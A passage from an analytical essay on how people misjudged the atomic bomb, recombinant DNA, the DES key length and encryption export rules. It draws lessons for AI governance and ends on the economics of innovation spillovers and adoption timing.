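The memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD Committee in 1940. One of its members, James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, remembered the 1939 measurement and saw that the estimated mass was surely too small. He also suspected that the measurement was too low, so he started a programme of experiments with Frisch at Liverpool, which corrected the estimate. In July 1941 the committee reported that a uranium bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive in the war.

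The United States had started earlier but had done much less. After a letter from Szilard and Albert Einstein, President Roosevelt set up a uranium committee in October 1939 under Lyman Briggs, a government scientist. It seldom met, and the American programme did not consider a fast-neutron bomb for two years. When the MAUD report arrived, Briggs filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He described the results to Ernest Lawrence, an influential physicist at Berkeley, and they pressed the case in Washington. *The atomic bomb* (2026) rightly credits the MAUD report with a profound effect on American thinking, but the report might have had none without Oliphant's visit.

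By Ord's figures, the American programme spent $15 million in its first three years and about $1.8 billion in the next three, more than a hundred times as much. The later sum equalled about nine days of American war spending, so money had not been the obstacle in 1941. Nor had ignorance of physics, because Britain had already done the calculation and sent it to the United States, where an official put it in a file.

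Germany had a better estimate of how much fissile material a bomb needed, but did less with it. The range reported to its army in spring 1942 included the true value, although its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, was less consistent, giving figures from ten kilograms to several tonnes at various times, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016). By April 1942, German physicists also had experimental evidence that a self-sustaining reaction was within reach, three months before the Americans did. They never used it to argue for a much larger programme. Their accurate knowledge had little effect because nobody turned it into a proposal that the government would fund.

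Estimates of cost were wrong in both directions. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr said in 1939 that making a bomb would require turning the United States into "one huge factory", but at its peak the project took about 0.4% of national output. The MAUD Committee expected a plant that could make ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, but the American uranium plants cost more than forty times that. The committee also underestimated the running cost per bomb by a factor of about seventy. It estimated the explosive force at 3,600 tonnes of TNT, about a quarter of that of the Hiroshima bomb.

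Optimism may have helped the project. Ord suggests that if the Americans had foreseen how hard it would be to detonate plutonium, they might have abandoned the material that eventually went into most of their bombs. But this does not make optimism a good policy, because governments that underestimate costs also start projects that fail, which fewer historians write about.

### Errors that nobody rechecked

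Several programmes lost years to mistakes that would have been fairly easy to correct. Britain, like Germany, wrongly ruled out carbon as a moderator. The Americans told the British about the error, but the Germans never discovered it. Soviet physicists considered only reactors in which uranium and moderator were evenly mixed, and they calculated correctly that these would need enriched uranium. In 1943 their spies reported that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium. The physicists then almost immediately found the better arrangement, with lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator.

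American and Soviet engineers also gave up on centrifuges for separating uranium-235. After the war, small teams got centrifuges to work with fairly minor changes, and the machines were about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. In all these cases, people tried or measured one version of a method and concluded that the method itself was no good, as a tester may do with an AI model after one poor prompt. Another group starting fresh might have found the error with little effort, but there were few such groups because of secrecy.

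In 1954, even experienced scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, seriously underestimated their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb. They expected it to release the energy of 5 million tonnes of TNT. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in its fuel, would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the other form. The explosion was three times as powerful as predicted, so the radioactive fallout covered a much larger area. It reached Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, who had played no part in the decision to hold the test.

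Ord uses this mistake to question an earlier calculation. In 1942 a group of physicists considered whether an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, and concluded it could not. They were right, but wartime secrecy kept outsiders from checking their work. The Castle Bravo scientists had more time and knew more about such reactions, but they still got an important figure wrong.

### Feasibility as a secret

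Ord argues that one of the most important secrets was that a bomb would work. Before 1945, a government that wanted one had to commit an enormous sum without knowing whether any amount it could afford would be enough, and if it spent too little, it lost everything it had spent.

Suppose a government values an atomic bomb at five times the cost of a programme to build one, but thinks the programme has only a 10% chance of success. The expected return is half the cost, so the government doesn't fund it. If another country then explodes a bomb, the chance of success may seem close to 100% and the expected return close to five times the cost. Funding the programme is now the better choice, even though the government has learned no technical details. Soviet leaders expanded their programme in 1942, after learning that other countries were working on a bomb, and expanded it again immediately after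 Hiroshima.

Secrecy can reveal that something is feasible. Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent American physicists and chemists had disappeared from the journals, and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb. The disappearance was noticeable because these people had been publishing regularly on a subject that everyone knew was important. A few scattered gaps would have meant little. Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided giving this signal.

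In August 1945 the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of the atomic bomb project, partly to define what scientists could now discuss. The first version included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the sentence from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

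The atomic bomb showed other countries that such a weapon was possible, but not how to build one. Soviet spies obtained perhaps 10,000 pages of technical information, which by common estimates shortened the Soviet bomb project by one to two years. An AI company that releases a new model likewise shows its competitors what is possible, even if it keeps its methods secret.

### Misjudged rivals

Many of the scientists who built the bomb did so because they feared that Germany would get one first. Frisch later explained that the idea was "reasonably obvious" and that some German scientists had very probably had it too. But Germany gave its programme low priority from 1942 and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Einstein said after the war that if he had known this, "I would have done nothing."

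The fear was reasonable given the evidence. Germany had begun official research in 1939, and by Ord's account it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States did on the bomb, so it could have afforded a large programme. But the Allies did surprisingly little spying on German nuclear research until late in the war. Because they knew so little about it, the Americans also worried that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material from a reactor, and by 1943 they were studying how to make such a weapon themselves. They stopped after deciding that Germany was unlikely to try it.

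American officials then made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) recounts that some believed the United States could keep its monopoly indefinitely. A 1946 law barred exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy. In July 1949, American intelligence put the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb at mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

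By the 1960s the error had reversed again, toward overestimating how far nuclear weapons would spread. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have ever built or acquired them. His fear may still have been justified, because it encouraged the treaties and controls that may have kept the number down. Forecasts about dangerous technology are hard to judge because a warning can look exaggerated after people have acted on it.

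### Does the case apply to AI?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. AI also has no equivalent of enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments can withhold. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have taken them to China, other manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number that developers need. Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the military value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

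An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that tens of firms and countries are developing AI, which makes its spread much harder to limit than that of nuclear weapons. It therefore recommends norms of responsible behaviour over attempts to lock down development.

These are good reasons not to copy the treaties and inspections that followed 1945, but they matter less for understanding how people judged fission before then. Whether or not a technology is a weapon, a scientist can mistake the limits of one design for the limits of the technology, and an official can file away an important report about it. The third objection also overstates the contrast, because whether a technology advances in a jump depends partly on the measure, as it does with AI test scores. Ord notes that nuclear explosives were millions of times as powerful as TNT per kilogram but probably no cheaper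 for the same explosive force. A conventional air raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people in a day, more than died immediately at Hiroshima.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered putting atomic energy under international control. It also provides warnings, because researchers can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

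That last argument makes the analogy rather too easy to defend, because both similarities and differences count in its favour. Hatz also included only works written to draw lessons from nuclear history, presumably by people who already thought this worthwhile. Her review shows what researchers use the comparison for, but it cannot show that the comparison improves their conclusions.

One successful weapon is also a small sample. Ord partly addresses this by comparing the programmes of five powers, which faced the same physics but made different mistakes. He doesn't assume that AI will follow the same course, and he acknowledges that AI companies are not fighting a world war. Even secrets kept as closely as those at Los Alamos leaked within roughly two months to two years. Ord concludes that an AI developer that postponed safety research until just before it built a very powerful system would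 have little time before its rivals caught up.

In the first report of the "What Is AI Like?" series from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer argues that nuclear governance would be a useful model if AI turns out to pose serious risks of broad harm, require great resources to acquire and use, and depend on physical assets that governments can monitor. Training a frontier model comes closer to meeting the last two conditions than running one does. Training requires a large concentration of chips, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can copy and run them. Enriched uranium cannot be copied, so a government that controls the supply still has some control after the method becomes public.

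## What did genetic engineering and encryption show about rules written too early?

Genes and computer code, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied. In the 1970s American scientists and officials wrote rules for genetic engineering before they knew how dangerous it was, and for encryption before they knew how widely people would need it. The biologists had overestimated the danger of accidents and relaxed their rules within a few years. Ordinary people came to depend on encryption more than the government had expected, and leftovers of its export rules still put them at risk in 2015.

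### The call for a moratorium

Bacteria carry some of their genes on small loops of DNA called plasmids. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut a loop open with an enzyme, insert a piece of DNA from another species and put the loop back into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the loop whenever it divides. The combined DNA is called recombinant DNA. The foreign piece is usually one gene or less, while the bacterium has thousands of its own, as Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

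Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned an early experiment of this kind with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that one of Berg's students described the plan at a workshop in 1971. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object that the virus's genes would end up in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed that part of the work.

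Some reassuring evidence already existed. Early batches of polio vaccine had accidentally contained SV40. In January 1973, scientists reviewed what they knew about the several million people who had received them and found no sign of extra cancers. But later that year, other researchers showed that a newly discovered enzyme made it easy to join DNA from almost any two sources, so many more laboratories could soon do such experiments.

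In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The letter also called for an international meeting and guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

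### What the Asilomar meeting decided

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They had little evidence to work with. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without detailed restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked which members of one expert panel had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic, and the panel admitted they had too little experience. On the third evening, lawyers described how courts might treat a laboratory whose organisms hurt somebody. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree on something themselves.

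Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, concluded that most recombinant DNA research should resume, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. Some experiments still had to wait, including those with DNA from highly dangerous organisms, those with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. They called their risk categories "interim assignments" and expected to revise them up or down. Only about four or five people voted against the final statement.

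The meeting's main technical idea was biological containment, which Sydney Brenner of Cambridge championed. Scientists would weaken the bacteria so that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. This would provide a second barrier if someone spilled a flask or a filter failed.

### The 1976 guidelines

NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, which roughly followed the four levels of risk the scientists had agreed on at Asilomar.

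| Risk level at Asilomar | Example of an experiment | Closest NIH level | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | P1 | Those of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | P2 | Safety cabinets for procedures that create a fine spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from monkeys or other warm-blooded animals into bacteria | P3 | Air flows into the laboratory, never out of it |
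| High | Making a very dangerous human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | P4 | Airtight cabinets with built-in gloves, airlocks, showers on leaving |

There were also three levels of biological containment. EK1 meant using K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories since the 1920s. EK2 and EK3 required versions of K-12 that scientists had weakened further, for example by making them sensitive to sunlight and bile or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. Every permitted experiment needed a specified combination of physical and biological containment.

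The volume of a culture mattered as well, because a larger spill releases more cells that can survive outside the laboratory. If one weakened cell in 100 million can survive there, and each millilitre of culture contains a billion cells, a spilled millilitre releases about ten survivors and a spilled ten-litre tank releases about 100,000.

The guidelines applied only to laboratories that received federal money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, some of which would have extended the rules to companies, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Many companies followed the guidelines anyway.

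Some towns wrote their own rules. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suspended P3 and P4 research in 1976 and appointed a review board. Its members included a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research with a few extra restrictions.

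### How NIH relaxed the rules

In June 1977, infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. According to Fredrickson, similar reasoning had been available at Asilomar, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb it.

*Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) tested whether the DNA of a mouse virus could cause an infection without the rest of the virus. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less infectious than the whole virus. Mice that ate the DNA did not become infected, even at doses at least a thousand times the amount that typically caused infection when injected.

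Recombinant DNA research provided another reason for confidence. In 1977 biologists discovered that animal genes contain long interruptions, which animal cells edit out before making a protein. Bacteria cannot do this, so a random piece of animal DNA is unlikely to make a working animal protein in a bacterium. Nobody at Asilomar could have known this, and the biologists who established it relied heavily on the technique that the meeting had restricted. If NIH had banned the research, biologists might have taken much longer to learn that the danger was small.

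*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how NIH then loosened its rules. In December 1978 NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. In January 1980 it relaxed the rules for K-12, which about 80% of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 from the guidelines. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, proposed making the whole system voluntary, but in 1982 the NIH advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep it mandatory for laboratories with NIH funding.

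The scientists at Asilomar had asked for constant reassessment, but the 1976 guidelines contained no procedure for changing them. The first revision took two and a half years. It added a procedure that let anyone propose a change and required the committee to discuss it in public. After that, NIH revised the guidelines about every three months.

### A costly overestimate or a cheap precaution?

In 1983 Talbot, a senior NIH official, wrote that scientists had "initially overestimated" the hazards. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, agree that those who saw no risk had been right. After millions of experiments, nobody had documented any harm to public health. They still defend the precautions, because the rules started out strict and were relaxed as knowledge grew, and because scientists avoided restrictive national legislation.

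Berg and Maxine Singer had helped to organise Asilomar, so they were judging their own work. Berg had also been less sure earlier. In March 1977, during the political uproar, he told a television interviewer that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. Researchers had lost time waiting for scarce high-containment laboratories. Some had expected delays from the start. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned in 1973 that safety precautions would reduce the number of research grants and slow the search for a way to control cancer.

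Nobody seems to have added up these losses, which would be hard because experiments that nobody tried leave few records. The losses were probably moderate. The general pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. Commercial products did arrive later than scientists had predicted in 1975, but Berg and Singer attributed this to unexpected technical difficulties. Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology despite its extra restrictions. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* credits the trust that public debate had built, although a city with Harvard and MIT might have done well anyway.

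The precaution was reasonable, even though no accidents followed. Buying fire insurance is not a mistake just because the house never burns down. In 1975 the scientists could not rule out a serious harm that could spread by itself, and they had an easy way to learn more while they worked. But the precaution was more burdensome than it had to be, because relaxing the guidelines took so long at first.

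Early caution about genetic engineering was also harder to reverse outside the laboratory. Berg and Singer complain that in 1995 regulators still treated genetically engineered plants more strictly than plants from traditional breeding, whose genetic changes are less well known. NIH could loosen its own guidelines by publishing a notice in the government's official journal, but it had no power over other agencies' habits, other countries' laws or shoppers' fears.

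### What Asilomar left out

The Asilomar organisers deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda. They later gave the impression that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons, had dealt with the matter. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) calls this a pretence and says the organisers feared an alarmist reaction. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, argues that the meeting was meant to support NIH's plan for voluntary controls, so its organisers had to exclude military and industrial uses.

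The American organisers also seem to have been unsure what the treaty covered. Three months after the meeting, Baltimore (1975) wrote on their behalf to the US arms control agency, warning that recombinant DNA techniques could allow people to design new biological weapons. He said the meeting had not discussed this because its members were more worried about public health, and he asked whether the treaty covered recombinant DNA. In 1982 the NIH advisory committee decided that it did, and declined to add a ban on weapons work to the guidelines.

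Meanwhile the Soviet Union, which had signed the convention, was building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Its main organisation, Biopreparat, employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus. Former members later described efforts to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, one of the experiments Berg's letter had asked scientists to put off. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

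American intelligence had known some of this. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* mentions that the United States had monitored the Soviet programme for decades. But the biologists at Asilomar had no access to such information, and the convention had no inspectors to check.

The biologists at Asilomar overestimated the risk of accidents and barely assessed the risk of deliberate misuse. Although discussing misuse there would not have stopped Biopreparat, it might have kept people from reading too much into the reassuring evidence that came later. The Falmouth specialists showed that a harmless laboratory strain would not become dangerous by accident, but a weapons designer would start with a dangerous organism and choose changes that made it worse.

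They also left out money. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had quietly applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

### The 2025 anniversary and mirror life

In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to mark the 50th anniversary of the 1975 conference there. They produced 27 statements, each supported by at least a tenth of attendees. One condemns biological weapons, which the 1975 conference did not address, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

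Containment had become harder because some engineered organisms are now meant to live outdoors. Farmers already use engineered nitrogen-fixing bacteria on millions of acres in the United States. John Marken of Caltech told Greenfieldboyce (2025) about bacteria that could live in concrete and repair its cracks. A P3 laboratory can't contain an organism designed to live in a bridge. Participants proposed a scale of environmental safety levels, but no agency had yet worked out how to measure the risks.

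Critics questioned whether scientists should write such rules. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the main legacy of 1975 is the model of scientists governing themselves, more than any particular rule. Civil society groups used the anniversary to reject that model in a statement reported in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025).

Voluntary restraint is also hard to maintain once people can download a tool. Evo 2 is an AI model that predicts and writes genetic sequences, and its developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had trained it on such data and posted the modified version online.

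The sharpest debate concerned mirror life. Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and doing so would probably take at least a decade. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making one. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it.

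Sceptics reply that a mirror bacterium would struggle to find food because it could not digest many natural nutrients. Those who warn against creating one point out that some nutrients have no handedness and that an engineer could enable the bacterium to digest others. Most of them also want to protect research on single mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some chemists fear that a ban on the organism will extend to the molecules.

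The false alarm over recombinant DNA gives some reason to doubt the new warning, but the two cases differ in what researchers can safely test. In the 1970s they could experiment with a weakened strain. A mirror bacterium that spread in the wild could not be removed, so researchers have to test its parts instead, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins. Waiting would also be less disruptive than it was in 1975, because no laboratory or company yet depends on mirror bacteria. Cobb argues that this is the right time for such a debate, before anyone has money at stake.

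### The dispute over the 56-bit key

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of k bits has 2^k possible values. If a cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try them one by one, which takes up to

T = 2^k / R seconds,

where R is the number of keys the attacker can test each second. Every extra bit doubles the work.

In the mid-1970s the US National Bureau of Standards chose a cipher from IBM as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), for use by government offices and banks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the design. IBM had planned on a 64-bit key, the NSA wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56.

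Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, objected that a 56-bit key was too short. In 1977 they described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It could try all 7.2 × 10^16 keys in 20 hours and would find the right one in about half that time on average. They estimated its cost at $20 million, which was too much for a criminal but well within the budget of an intelligence agency. Officials disputed the estimate and kept the 56-bit key.

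In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, ended the argument by building such a machine for about $250,000. It tested roughly 90 billion keys a second and found a DES key in 56 hours.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time for the 1998 machine to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6.5 years |
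| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^20 years |

The result supported Diffie and Hellman's conclusion more than their cost estimate. Per dollar, the 1998 machine tested only about seven times as many keys per second as they had promised for 1977, or nearly twenty times after allowing for inflation. Chips had improved by far more than that in 21 years, so their machine would probably have cost much more than $20 million in 1977, although the foundation's small, low-budget project is not a perfect comparison. Like Frisch and Peierls's figure for uranium, their estimate was wrong but led to the right conclusion.

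Critics were wrong about another part of DES. The NSA had been involved in designing the S-boxes, the tables that do much of the scrambling, and many people suspected a secret weakness. Around 1990, academic cryptographers published a powerful new attack and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. IBM's designers then revealed that they had known of the attack since 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it, but had kept quiet at the NSA's request. Outsiders could tell from public facts that the key was too short, but judging the tables required knowledge that the government was keeping secret.

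### The export limits

American law treated encryption as a munition, like tanks and missiles, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. By the 1990s the government routinely approved software for export only if it used 40-bit keys. Makers of web browsers therefore produced a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. In 1995 a French student broke a message from the weak version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using idle computers at his and other institutions.

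The policy assumed that the United States could keep strong encryption from foreigners. That was already doubtful in 1978, when three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published RSA, a practical method that lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Any programmer who read the paper could use the method. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Opponents of the rules printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts.

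Officials also underestimated how much civilians would need encryption. When the rules began, its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies. By the mid-1990s people were sending credit card numbers over the internet, and American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors without such limits. In 1996 a federal judge ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a student who wanted to publish an encryption program, and held that computer code is speech. The government moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive export list that year, and in January 2000 it removed most of the remaining limits on retail and open-source products.

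### The danger left in the software

The weak ciphers remained in use after the rule ended. When a browser connects to a secure website, the browser and the website's server first select a cipher that both support. Programmers had included "export" ciphers in the 1990s so that foreign browsers could connect to American websites. After 2000 nobody needed them, but removing them had no visible benefit and might have cut off a few old machines, so they stayed in widely used software for another fifteen years.

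In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as the wi-fi in a café, changes the browser's opening message so that the browser appears to request export encryption. A server that still supports it replies with a 512-bit RSA key. RSA keys have to be longer than DES keys because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number instead of guessing the key. The browser should reject a weak key it never requested, but bugs in software from Apple, Google and Microsoft let it through. By 2015 anyone could factor a 512-bit number in less than half a day with about $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same weak key until they were restarted, so an attacker could factor it once and then read many visitors' traffic. More than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable.

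Two months later, David Adrian and colleagues described Logjam, a similar attack on another way of agreeing on a key, the Diffie–Hellman exchange. This method relies on a large prime number, and the export version used primes of only 512 bits. Most of the work of breaking it depends only on the prime, and most of the vulnerable servers shared the same one. After a week of computation on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. The flaw was in the protocol itself, so even a browser without bugs was vulnerable. Logjam affected about 8% of the million most popular websites.

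The export limits were only part of the cause. Programmers wrote the bugs that FREAK exploited, and administrators could have switched off the old ciphers years earlier. An attacker also needed to control part of the connection, and there is no public evidence of large thefts by either method. Still, the people at risk in 2015 included Americans, whom the rule was supposed to protect, and many who had been children when the government repealed it. This externality was delayed by fifteen years or more. Officials who weaken a product to control it need to consider who will still be running it after the policy changes.

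### The three cases side by side

| Case | The error | Direction | The rule | Who paid | How easily the rule was undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Many thought a bomb impossible or remote; American officials later expected a long monopoly | Too low | Secrecy, voluntary in 1940 and by law from 1946 | Allies and companies shut out of nuclear research | Congress loosened it in 1954, but much secrecy remains |
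| Recombinant DNA | Scientists feared that harmless bacteria might become dangerous by accident | Too high for accidents; weapons ignored | A pause, then graded containment | Researchers, and perhaps patients who waited for new drugs | Slowly until 1978, then easily; stricter rules for crops lasted |
| DES key | Officials thought 56 bits would be enough | Too low about attackers | A national standard with a short key | Banks and other users who had to replace it | A successor came in 2001, but replacing equipment took years |
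| Encryption exports | Officials thought they could keep strong ciphers from foreigners | Too high about control, too low about civilian need | Licences, and weak keys for export | Software companies, foreign customers, then web users in 2015 | By regulation in 2000, in software only after 2015 |

How easily people could undo a rule depended largely on whether it was written in a guideline or built into software. Once NIH had a procedure, it could change a guideline in three months, but nobody could recall a cipher from millions of computers.

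In *Concluding Observations*, a chapter for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Harris ranks nuclear technology as the easiest for governments to control, biology next and information technology as the hardest. Making a nuclear weapon takes rare materials that only a few countries can produce. Biological weapons could come from any of more than 125 organisms and toxins, many of them in ordinary laboratories, while writing malicious software takes only a computer. She adds that governments have accepted strict limits only when many lives were at stake.

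This ranking explains why encryption spread despite the export limits and why NIH, which paid for much of the research, could enforce its rules. It does little to show whether the rules were needed, since a government can misjudge the danger of a technology it can easily control. Encryption also fits her scheme poorly, because she is mainly concerned with cyber weapons and encryption mostly protects people. Controlling it more successfully would have left more people exposed.

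These cases are all famous, so like remembered forecasts they are a poor guide to how often people are wrong. Suppose officials judge 80 technologies out of 100 about right and badly misjudge the other 20. If historians write up ten of the bad misjudgements but only two of the other 80 cases, ten of the twelve case studies will be about serious mistakes. A reader would conclude that officials are badly wrong more than 80% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

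Stories with a clear ending are also more likely to become famous. Issues in Science and Technology includes a less dramatic case, the polygraph, or lie detector, which a Californian police officer developed in 1921. American courts soon refused to accept its results, but no one regulated its use elsewhere. By 1983 employers and others outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year, mostly to job applicants, although there was little evidence that the device worked. Congress did not bar most private employers from using it until 1988. People had overestimated the polygraph for more than sixty years, and applicants had lost jobs because of its readings. No explosion or broken cipher exposed the mistake, so the polygraph seldom appears in lists of lessons from history.

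## Who bears the costs and gains of a new technology, and how fast should it be adopted?

Employers chose to use the polygraph, but its errors harmed job applicants. The gains from new technology also go largely to people who had no part in developing it. Economists have measured those gains better than the harms, which rarely have a market price.

### How much innovators keep

In 2004 the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create. Competitors copy a new product or method, prices fall, and most of the benefit goes to consumers. His *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy Revised* added estimates for major industries and also found that, between 1948 and 2001, American producers captured only a tiny fraction of the social returns from technological advances.

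Because companies keep so small a share of an invention's value, they will turn down many worthwhile projects. Suppose an invention would be worth $100 million to society and cost $5 million to develop. A company that expects to keep only $2 million of that value won't develop it, even though its value to society is twenty times its cost.

The evidence on research and development (R&D) spending is more direct. When a company does research, others working on similar technology can learn from it, while those selling similar products may lose customers. The lost customers are a gain to the company that did the research but not to society as a whole. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated the two effects using data on American firms and changes in federal and state tax incentives. These incentives lead a firm to do more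 research for reasons unrelated to how promising its field is. The learning effect was larger, and the social returns to R&D were at least twice the private returns. Smaller firms produced lower social returns because more of them worked in technological niches, where fewer others could use the results.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from 3 to 4. The ratio of 50 that Nordhaus's 2% seems to imply isn't comparable, because his figure is the share of all the value from new technology that producers keep, while the ratio of 4 compares the returns on one more dollar of research. Both approaches show large spillovers, but they largely miss harms such as fraud or lost privacy, which hardly appear in figures for sales and output.

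### Why the market can be too slow and too fast at once

A company that receives only part of the benefit of its product usually bears only part of the harm too. Suppose a company could finish either of two AI tools for $5 million each. One finds faults in other firms' software, and would earn the company $3 million and save everyone else $40 million. The other writes persuasive messages, and would earn the company $12 million but make fraud easier, costing the public $30 million. The company would lose $2 million on the first tool and make $7 million on the second, so it releases only the one that harms the public.

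The two mistakes do not cancel out, even if the overall pace of innovation looks about right. A subsidy for all AI products would encourage the harmful tool too, and a tax on all of them would make the useful one even less attractive. Governments could do better by paying for research and restricting particular uses, since spillovers come largely from research and harm comes largely from use. This works less well when publishing the research also makes the finished product available to everyone, as when a developer posts a model's weights.

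Restrictions can also discourage innovation. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, cites a study which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after suppliers faced possible legal liability for more kinds of harm.

Even a company that bore every cost and received every benefit would have to decide when to adopt. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a single firm that chooses between deploying AI now, running a pilot and waiting. Better models keep coming out, and a firm may not be able to fit them into a system it has already paid for. Early deployment makes sense if the immediate gains are large and the system can incorporate later improvements. A firm with many unconnected pilots may be failing to commit or may be building useful skills, and adoption statistics look the same in both cases. AI adoption is therefore probably slow in part because some firms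 are right to wait.

### A model of adoption under the threat of disaster

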